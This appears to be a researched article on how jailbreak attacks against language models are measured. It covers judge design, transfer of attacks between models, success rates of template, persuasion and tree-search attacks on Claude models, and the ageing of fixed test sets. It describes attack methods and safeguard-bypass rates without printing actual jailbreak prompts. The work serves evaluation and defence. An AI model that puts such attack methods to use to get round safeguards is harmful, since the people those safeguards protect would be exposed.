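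$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two range from 0 to 1, so a vague or incoherent reply scores close to zero even if the model did not refuse. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum reply length can also change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

This probably explains part of the decline from the first published figures. Zou and colleagues reported that their suffixes succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues used the same kind of attack and got 47 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 4 per cent on GPT-4. They attribute their lower results mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. They also searched for suffixes on Vicuna alone, whereas Zou and colleagues used several models and so probably found suffixes that worked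 more widely.

### Why some jailbreaks work on other models

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model it wasn't designed for. Transfer also matters when developers update a model, because a prompt stored before the update was designed for what is effectively a different model.

Zou and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their suffixes worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude. They guessed that this was because they had developed the suffixes on Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, jailbreaks would transfer best between models that process text in similar ways.

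Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open models from three families. They ran 10,329 prompts on every model, collected ten replies to each prompt, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT's judge. They used the average score as the measure of a prompt's strength on that model, and counted the prompt as successful on another model if its best reply there scored at least 0.5.

They measured the similarity of two models with harmless prompts only. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called its representation, and prompts that the model treats as alike have representations close together. For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers found the 100 nearest neighbours in both models and calculated

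$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in at least one}}$$

If two models agreed on 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. None of the highly similar pairs had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

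A correlation like this could have another cause, such as shared training data. The researchers therefore trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, using three pairs from different families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, even though the imitator's training included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. This supports the guess about Vicuna.

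Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at nonsensical suffixes. Earlier research had found that refusal in several open models depends largely on a single direction in the representation: the further a prompt lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. Ball and colleagues found three quantities that correlate strongly with transfer:

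- how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction
- how strongly the suffix pushes the representation back
- how far the suffix moves it in directions unrelated to refusal

The first of these depends on the request, not the suffix, so a suffix may keep working for some requests after it has failed for others.

Readable jailbreaks may transfer better than nonsensical ones. When Chu and colleagues transferred jailbreaks from Vicuna to seven other models, the most successful ones started from a handwritten template and worked 60 per cent of the time on average. Nonsensical suffixes worked 34 per cent of the time, less than the 39 per cent for the questions without any jailbreak. Chu and colleagues suggest that transfer often depends more on a prompt's meaning than on its exact characters.

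Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks for large models also work on small ones. If they do, a developer could try each incoming prompt on a small model first and block it if the reply is harmful.

For a fixed test set, the transfer results suggest that a minor model update would first disable the jailbreaks that barely worked on the old version. Strong ones should survive until the developer trains against them or the new model represents text quite differently. Angell and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their 20 models include several successive versions, but they pooled all the pairs in their analysis. They also used open models with no filters around them, so their results may not carry over to hosted services.

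## Fixed prompts against current models: measurements from 2025 and 2026

In 2026, well-known jailbreak templates hardly ever worked on Anthropic's newer models, but attacks that wrote new prompts for each request still succeeded several per cent of the time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested both on the same models with the same harmful requests. It was first published in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco added results for Fable 5.1 some months later.

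### Three Claude models and four kinds of attack

Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and used four kinds of attack:

- Fixed templates put each request into six standard disguises, whatever the target replied.
- In one-shot persuasion, another language model reworded the request once to make it more persuasive.
- In repeated rewriting, the attacking model read each refusal and revised its prompt, for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel attempts.
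- In tree search, the attacking model wrote several versions, dropped the weak ones and developed the promising ones, for up to three rounds.

During the attacks, a fast automatic scorer flagged replies that looked like successes. Five language models from five companies then judged every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four of the models rated it harmful.

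| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
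| Persuasion and tree search together | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

Tree search had 50 times the templates' success rate per attempt on Opus 4.8, but the two methods count attempts differently. A template attempt is a single prompt, and each request got six of them. A tree search attempt is a whole search, which could send the target about two dozen prompts with Franco's settings. Counted per request, the templates worked on at most 80 of 7,826 requests (1.0 per cent) on Opus 4.8 and at most 0.2 per cent on Fable 5. By that count, tree search was still at least 8 times as successful as the templates on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as successful on Fable 5.

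Adaptation explains only part of it. About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models worked in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply from the target. Those prompts were new but not yet adapted to the model.

From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, successes fell by 79 per cent for template attacks and 86 per cent for persuasion attacks, but by only 41 per cent for tree search attacks.

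A stored catalogue of jailbreaks showed an even steeper fall. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks they disclose, runs its whole catalogue against every new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Going by the catalogue alone, Fable 5 was eight times as hard to jailbreak as Opus 4.8. Going by tree search, it was 1.7 times as hard. (The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 before 0DIN had finished. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so there is no success rate to compare.)

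Such a catalogue would show some decline even if models never improved, because each jailbreak was included for working on some model at the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 candidate prompts each have a 10 per cent chance of working on either of two equally robust models, independently. A collector who keeps the 100 or so that work on the first model will find that only about 10 work on the second. Real jailbreaks often transfer between related models, so the effect should be weaker, but it always makes the later model look better.

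### An update that weakened a model

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the least robust. On the two kinds of attack that all three faced, its attack success rate was 8.19 per cent, three times that of Fable 5. Most of the increase came from persuasion, which worked on 33 requests with Fable 5 and on 597 with Fable 5.1.

In the same update, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent, while that of persuasion on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5 to 15.7 per cent. A test set mostly of child-safety requests could have shown progress while one about fraud showed a decline in safety.

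Franco used a newer attacking model in the later round, which weakens the comparison. Franco argues that a better attacker should help every kind of attack about equally, whereas persuasion successes rose eighteenfold and tree search successes less than doubled. This argument seems weak, because persuasion gets only one try and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while a search can recover from a clumsy first prompt. The child-safety result is better evidence, since a stronger attacker should not have made that rate fall. Franco is confident only about the direction of the change and has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

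Empty replies also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 gave an empty reply in 44 per cent of the matched attempts, compared with 24 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, at 10.1 per cent on Opus 4.8, 9.7 on Fable 5 and 12.1 on Fable 5.1. The success rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 3.1 per cent on Opus 4.8, 0.7 on Fable 5 and 9.5 on Fable 5.1.

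Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from declining to engage. That is probably right, though an empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does. Models may also differ in which prompts they answer, since one that goes silent on the most blatant requests is left with milder ones. The difference between silence and refusal matters most when a developer wants the next version to be less evasive, because protection that depends on silence may disappear.

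Franco did not run the fixed templates on Fable 5.1, so this study cannot show whether they would have revealed the weakening. The templates had succeeded only 17 times on Fable 5, so only a large change would have been detectable.

### Twelve models in order of release

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period. It applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

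Newer models may well be safer, but the study's design would probably produce a similar trend even if they weren't. To save money and treat the methods alike, the researchers used two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, to generate attacks wherever a method needed a model to work on. Some of the methods normally adapt to the model they target. Here they adapted to an older model, and the researchers used the resulting attacks as a fixed test set for all the others. Newer models may have resisted these attacks because they were safer or because the attacks were made for a different model. Generating new attacks for each model would have helped to separate the two explanations.

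The trend had exceptions. Jailbreaks succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow the complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. Larger models understood the instructions and, when the jailbreak got past their safety training, answered in full. A low success rate can therefore also mean that the model is too weak to be useful to the attacker, and a more capable successor may have a higher rate even if its safety training is no worse.

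### What the judge adds or removes

To test their own judge, Huang and colleagues had people label 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing every reply that contained a stock refusal phrase. The published precision and recall imply that only 73 of the 330 were successful jailbreaks. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would have counted all 330 as successful, about four and a half times as many.

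Some language-model judges did little better. Huang and colleagues rebuilt Chu and colleagues' judge with GPT-4o mini, and it marked about 305 of the 330 replies as successes. The absolute success rates in Chu and colleagues' study are therefore probably too high, although their comparison of GPT-3.5 before and after an update used the same judge both times.

Judges can also be too strict. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's scoring instructions on GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, it classified none of the 73 successes as successful.

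Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the most extreme disagreement. In October 2026 they reported on eight attacks against three small open models, with 50 requests from AdvBench and three different judges. The table gives the average success rates for three of the attacks and for all eight:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT's criteria |
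|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The third judge's low figure is much more accurate, because 31 of the 50 replies that Nguyen and colleagues read merely translated the request back into English. But no judge was the strictest on every attack. The fictional scenario had no successes under the classifier and 56 out of 150 under StrongREJECT's criteria.

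Disagreements between judges do not cancel out when a tester compares attacks or models. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million replies, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for individual attacks and up to 24 for individual models.

The first version of Franco's study used a majority vote of three judges, one of which confirmed almost everything. Tree search then had a success rate of 11.5 per cent on Opus 4.8. With the later five-judge panel, the rate for the same attacks was 8.5 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate under the new panel was 8.75 per cent, slightly higher than Opus 4.8's, but anyone who compared it with the old 11.5 per cent would have thought that Fable 5.1 resisted tree search better.

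Because Franco kept each judge's verdict, it is possible to see how the combined rate for persuasion and tree search depends on the number of judges who must agree:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
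| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule, well ahead of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks between the second and third rows. The sharp drop in the last row comes largely from one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20 per cent of the flagged replies, while the others confirmed 58 to 67 per cent.

### What the number of attempts adds

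More attempts raise the success rate even if the attack is no better. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that this can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack that could draw up to 25 replies per request succeeded on 64 per cent of requests, and a fictional scenario with one reply succeeded on 32 per cent. When both were allowed up to five replies, the fictional scenario rose to 66 per cent and rewriting fell to 16 per cent. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of replies does not explain the whole change. By the formula, five attempts should have taken the fictional scenario from 32 to 85 per cent, but it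 reached only 66, probably because some requests are much harder than others and repeating those helps less.

Llama 2 was also given 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of the judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, half of the requests succeeded at least once under StrongREJECT's criteria, and about 42 per cent did according to an informal reading by hand.

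A single run can easily miss a weakness of this size. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 50 per cent after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.7 per cent per try. One run through all 50 requests would then produce no successes about 70 per cent of the time. In those cases the tester would report a success rate of zero, even though about half of the requests would succeed within 100 tries.

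Beyer and colleagues point out that extra attempts also give the judge more opportunities to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, an attack that produces 24 harmless replies has a 21 per cent chance of a false success. With 96 harmless replies, the chance is 62 per cent.

Franco's repeated rewriting attack could send up to 96 prompts per request. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the attempts that the fast scorer had flagged as successful. This gave a success rate of 7.66 per cent, compared with around 49 per cent without the panel. For tree search, which used fewer prompts, the panel confirmed 54 per cent of the flagged attempts.

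### Results on later models

Tests of models from later in 2026 use several different measures, so their figures can't be added directly to Franco's table. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, it was 5.7 per cent for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance of getting past Gemini's chemical weapons safeguards and about 50 for Astra's. Gray Swan, a security company, takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions and keeps the test items private.

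*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested whether four models could be jailbroken into helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts.

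The result for Fable 5 is closer to Franco's than it might seem. Tree search succeeded on only 0.6 per cent of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. Persuasion and tree search together succeeded in 21.7 per cent of attempts on misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, probably because OpenAI's figures measure the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI also had to get past the filters.

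*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Developers have had the most opportunity to train against common techniques, so a good score may be weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

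### Why an outdated test looks like a pass

Codebreakers and evaluators find out in very different ways that a method has failed. When the Germans dropped double encipherment, Hut 6 could no longer read Red, and nobody could have mistaken this for success, because success meant readable German. Codebreakers knew at once when a method had failed, even if they did not always know why, as when the Poles lost the naval traffic in May 1937.

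An evaluator using outdated jailbreaks gets the same list of refusals that a safe model would produce. Developers hope for this result, so they have less reason to look for a fault in the test.

How much a low success rate tells the evaluator depends on how often a vulnerable model would produce one too. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model is robust or vulnerable, and that a robust model always gets a low rate. With up-to-date attacks, perhaps only 10 per cent of vulnerable models would get a low rate. With old prompts, it might be 80 per cent. After a low rate, Bayes' theorem gives

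$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{low rate, new attacks}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{low rate, old prompts}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

In this invented example, the old prompts raise the evaluator's estimate only from 50 to 56 per cent.

A second invented example shows how an evaluator could misread an update. The evaluator has 200 stored jailbreaks, each for a different harmful request, and also runs an adaptive attack on the same requests. The judge and the number of attempts stay the same before and after the update.

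| Test | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 60 of 200 (30%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Adaptive attack | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

If the tester used only the fixed set, they would report that the update had removed 97 per cent of successful jailbreaks, but the adaptive attack lost only a sixth of its successes. If the update had made every attack harder by the same proportion, the fixed set would also have fallen to 25 per cent. The further fall from 25 to 1 per cent applies only to the stored prompts and others like them.

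Even the fall from 30 to 25 per cent against the adaptive attack could be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points. The tester would need about 1,250 requests per round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size, though comparing the same requests before and after could reduce this number. The fall on the fixed set is far too large to be chance, so it looks like the stronger result, but it applies to a narrower question.

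For the public, the risk depends on which attacks people use. If a share $w$ of attempts uses the stored prompts and the rest are adaptive, the overall success rate after the update is

$$w \times 1\% + (1-w) \times 25\%$$

This comes to 3.4 per cent with 90 per cent stored prompts, and 13 per cent with half. Attackers whose old prompts no longer work have reason to try something else, so the update itself is likely to lower $w$.

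Adding more prompts of the same kind does not solve this problem. The 17 template successes on Fable 5 came from 46,956 attempts, so the true rate for those templates and requests probably lies between 0.02 and 0.06 per cent. But tree search succeeded on 5.02 per cent of the same requests to the same model. A low success rate is evidence of low risk only for prompts like those in the sample.

A test result also applies only to the set-up that the evaluator tested. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, made jailbreaks for seven older open models under their default settings. They then ran the same prompts after adding ordinary system instructions that gave the model a personality. The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2 to 58 per cent, while that of another on Llama 3.1 8B could fall from 54 to 2 per cent. In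 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak than the default did. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of the personalities, so a test without jailbreaks would have found no difference.

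## Renewed tests and the case for keeping old ones

When stored jailbreaks stop working, testers can collect new ones and freeze those as the next test set. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this work. Every model faces the same prompts until the next rebuild, and testers run the compute-heavy search for jailbreaks only once per edition.

### How Jailbreak Distillation works

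The researchers started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and four small open models, which they called development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They ran four existing attack programs on these models to turn the requests into a large pool of jailbreak prompts, then selected 500 as the test set. The simplest selection rule kept the prompts that had jailbroken the most development models. To rebuild the set, a tester adds newer models or attacks and runs the process again.

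Zhang and colleagues judged test sets by three criteria:

- Effectiveness is the attack success rate, averaged over all the models under test.
- Separability is the share of model pairs that the set can tell apart, meaning that the 95 per cent confidence intervals of their success rates do not overlap.
- Diversity has two measures. Coverage is the share of the original requests that appear in the set at all. Versatility is the share that succeed at least once on a given model, averaged over the models.

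They compared several sets on ten models that had played no part in the construction:

| Test set | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests without a jailbreak | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreaks | 27.4% | 75.6% | 42.1% | 97.5% |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing fixed set | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Random choice from the new pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
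| Prompts that jailbroke the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

Selection raised effectiveness from 53 to 82 per cent, but the most effective set was the worst of the six at telling models apart. It separated 32 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, compared with 39 for the random choice. When most prompts work on most models, success rates cluster near 100 per cent, just as they cluster near zero when prompts are outdated. The most effective set also left out more than a fifth of the original requests. Choosing the best prompts for each request seems the better compromise.

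In a wider test on 13 models, including larger and newer ones, the prompts had a higher success rate on ten of them than their average on the development models. This is surprising, because prompts chosen because they work on one group of models normally do worse on another. It probably happened because Llama 2 7B, which refuses often, lowered the development average.

According to the paper, every model outside the construction exceeded 60 per cent, but one of its tables gives only 7 per cent for Llama 3 8B RR, a version of Llama 3 that researchers had trained specifically to resist attacks. (If it was one of the ten models behind the 81.8 per cent average, the other nine averaged about 90.) Llama 3 8B RR is close in size and origin to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the development models, yet it resisted nearly all the prompts. So a set built this way can fail on a closely related model if the developer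 has improved its defences.

A set built on today's development models will therefore probably age like any other fixed set until someone rebuilds it. How much the rebuild helps depends on the new prompts. When Zhang and colleagues built a second set without any of the first set's prompts, it put only 4 of the 45 model pairs in a different order. This consistency is good for comparing editions, but it may also mean that the new prompts had much the same strengths as the old ones. A model trained on the first set, or on more examples made with the same attack programs, might then be well prepared for the second.

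New attacks and new development models should help more, and adding either raised effectiveness in the experiments. But the development models were small and open, and had no filters around them. Even tree search aimed at Fable 5 succeeded on only about 5 per cent of requests, so prompts selected on much weaker models might hardly work on it. Zhang and colleagues do not present their method as a replacement for red-teaming.

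Tests of ability are easier to renew than jailbreak tests. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates reasoning puzzles from random seeds, each with a provably unique answer, so leaks of old puzzles do no harm. A new puzzle can be as hard as the last one, but a new jailbreak made by a familiar method may not work, because the developer may have trained the model against that method.

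### How quickly jailbreaks changed in 2023

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied change from the defender's side. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector to tell them apart. The detector was a small language model that read each prompt before it reached the chatbot.

They trained one version of the detector on the first month and did not update it. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months. Over the whole period it missed 4.2 per cent.

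Another version of the detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers trained a new detector as if those labels were correct. It missed only 0.3 per cent, the same as a detector retrained every week on human labels. This can work only if most new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for last week's detector to recognise them. It also needs a good detector to start from. With only one initial week of human labels and monthly retraining, the self-labelling detector missed 4.4 per cent, about the same as the 4.5 per cent missed by one that was never retrained (both at a slightly higher rate of false alarms).

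Piet and colleagues conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly. Their data may make the change look slower than it was, because they simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks instead of taking them from logs of real use. The simulation used archived copies of a website where people voted on 76 handwritten jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten, about half according to total votes and half according to how fast the votes were growing. A jailbreak keeps most of its votes after it stops working, so the draws by total votes probably favoured old jailbreaks more than real users would have. The study also assumes that attackers did not know about the detector.

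Sudden change was a bigger problem. The weekly retrained detector caught only 12 per cent of prompts with nonsensical suffixes and 9 per cent of prompts from another automated attack. Its training data included neither kind. Suppose a service receives 1,000 jailbreak prompts. At the last month's rates, the fixed detector would miss 55 of them and the retrained detector would miss 3. If attackers then used nonsensical suffixes in 100 of the 1,000, the retrained detector would miss about 88 of those.

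To find such attacks, the researchers also built a monitor that did not rely on a prompt's style. When a prompt drew a harmful reply, the monitor separated the jailbreak from the request, combined the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and sent the new prompts to a small model. If the replies covered at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flagged the original prompt. It caught 59 per cent of the prompts with nonsensical suffixes and 40 per cent of the others. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts to new attacks. Those attacks could also be added to the next edition of a test set.

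Because attackers' prompts change slowly, a test collection several months old may still resemble most of what they send. But the old prompts may no longer work. A detector can recognise a jailbreak such as AIM long after models have begun to refuse it.

### What identical prompts make possible

Running the same prompts before and after an update makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 stored prompts succeed 100 times on the old version of a model and 120 times on the new one. If each version had faced its own random sample of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points, and a rise of 2 points could easily be chance. With identical prompts, the tester can see which results changed. If 30 prompts newly succeed and 10 newly fail, the standard error is

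$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 10 - (30-10)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.63 \text{ percentage points}$$

The rise is now more than three standard errors.

Other researchers can also repeat the test if they have the prompts, the judge and the model's weights, while adaptive attacks are harder to repeat exactly. With fixed prompts, the tester also doesn't have to decide how much effort to spend attacking each model.

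Old prompts can reveal old failures that have returned. Software engineers keep a test for each bug they fix and rerun all the tests after every change, a practice called regression testing. AI developers have the same reason to keep old jailbreaks. Further training may weaken a refusal, and relaxing a filter to let more harmless requests through may also let an old jailbreak through. An attacker needs no skill to use a published jailbreak that has started working again.

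Stored prompts are also the natural way to check whether a fix works. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked, in over 99 per cent of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This shows little about other jailbreaks, but Anthropic can run the same check on every later version.

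Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a decline that standard prompts detected. Anthropic sent plain harmful requests in seven languages to its recent models, without system instructions or its usual filters. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply 5.3 per cent of the time and Fable 5 did so 3.1 per cent of the time, a difference well beyond the reported margins of error. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail.

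Both Fable models gave harmful replies only about 0.5 per cent of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses on its website. A tester who used only the website would have missed the decline, which could still affect customers who supply their own instructions.

The main objection to fixed sets is that they are little use for comparing models once nearly every model scores close to zero. If jailbreaks succeed 60 per cent of the time on one model and 30 per cent on another, a tester needs about 40 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, detecting the same twofold difference takes about 4,700 prompts per model, far more than the usual public sets contain.

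This is a good reason not to rank current models by old jailbreaks, but it does not affect regression testing. In a regression test, the tester expects every old jailbreak to fail, so one that works again is worth investigating even if it hardly changes the average.

Replacing the set makes ranking possible again, but new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. *Agent Island* (2026), which tests AI models by having them play games against one another, describes this problem in tests of ability, where introducing harder tasks makes it difficult to measure progress over time. It mentions an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from different benchmarks, so that even models with no tests in common can be compared. Jailbreak testers could link two editions by running some older models on both. This is easy with open models, whose weights stay available, but developers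 withdraw hosted models.

### Keeping the prompts secret

A fixed set should last longer if developers cannot train on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the kinds of attack used, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the attack prompts and the details of the judge. If developers knew those details, they could learn to satisfy the judge without making a model safer. Authorised auditors and researchers can inspect the full records.

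The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Maple and colleagues sent each request to eight open models, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1 to 18.7 per cent. They call the difference of 7.6 percentage points the resilience gap.

The models' safety on plain requests was a poor predictor of their safety under attack. The share of unsafe replies rose from 1.6 to 16.7 per cent for violent crime and from 3.7 to 17.9 per cent for weapons that can kill indiscriminately. For sexual content, where the models had been least safe on plain requests, it fell from 20.3 to 17.7 per cent.

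Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised and refused the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or answered in a form that the judge could not read. The results cannot distinguish these explanations. Keeping the prompts secret does not rule out the first, because MLCommons uses known attacks, and a developer can train a model against the same methods without seeing the prompts.

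The judge's published error rates are hard to reconcile with these results. On replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates it would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of all replies, even if every reply was safe, but it flagged only 18.7 per cent under attack. The labelled replies were probably much harder to judge than the rest. The error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the results, and outsiders cannot rejudge the replies.

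Test prompts are also hard to keep secret when a tester uses a developer's own service, because they pass through the developer's computers. All eight models in this benchmark have published weights, so MLCommons did not have to take that risk.

Secrecy also does not solve the problem of comparing editions. An earlier version of the benchmark found a resilience gap of 19.8 percentage points, and the new version found a gap of 7.6. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this fall as progress, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. For the three smaller models in the new version, the average gap was about 21 points, close to the old result.

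### The options compared

| Option | Cost | Comparability | Exposure to contamination | What a low score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fixed set | Low | High between models and over time, until most scores approach zero | High, and grows with age | These known prompts seldom work on this version |
| Secret fixed set | Low to run, but storage and audits cost extra | High, but outsiders cannot repeat the test | Lower, though developers may know the methods and hosted services receive the prompts | The model resists unfamiliar examples of the chosen attacks |
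| Periodically rebuilt set | High at each rebuild, then low | High within an edition; comparing editions requires models tested on both | Limited if each edition adds new kinds of attack | The model resists prompts that recently worked on other models |
| Adaptive attack | High for every model | Lower, because results depend on the attacker and its budget | Low for the prompts, higher for a familiar attack method | This attacker rarely succeeded within this budget |

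A developer can run a fixed set after every minor update and save adaptive attacks, which can require far more replies, for major ones. A set of 500 prompts needs 500 replies, whereas an adaptive attack on 500 requests with up to 96 prompts each could need 48,000.

### How Anthropic and MLCommons test in 2026

MLCommons keeps its test secret and also renews it. For version 1.1, it plans to add more attacks, have people label more replies and draw the requests from the official prompt set of its general safety benchmark. It publishes each model's overall result but does not break it down by kind of harm, because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error for those results. MLCommons, which is not a government tester, has advised the committee responsible for the international standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 on disclosure.

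Anthropic uses standard prompts, renewed tests and adaptive attacks together. The standard prompts change somewhat over time. The Fable 5.1 system card says that routine updates have changed older models' results since earlier cards. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one card than across cards.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its influence operations tests with 16 new scenarios, each used for ten conversations, and began to count partial help as a failure. It had already updated its surveillance tests for Sonnet 5 in June 2026, saying it did so to keep up with evolving threats.

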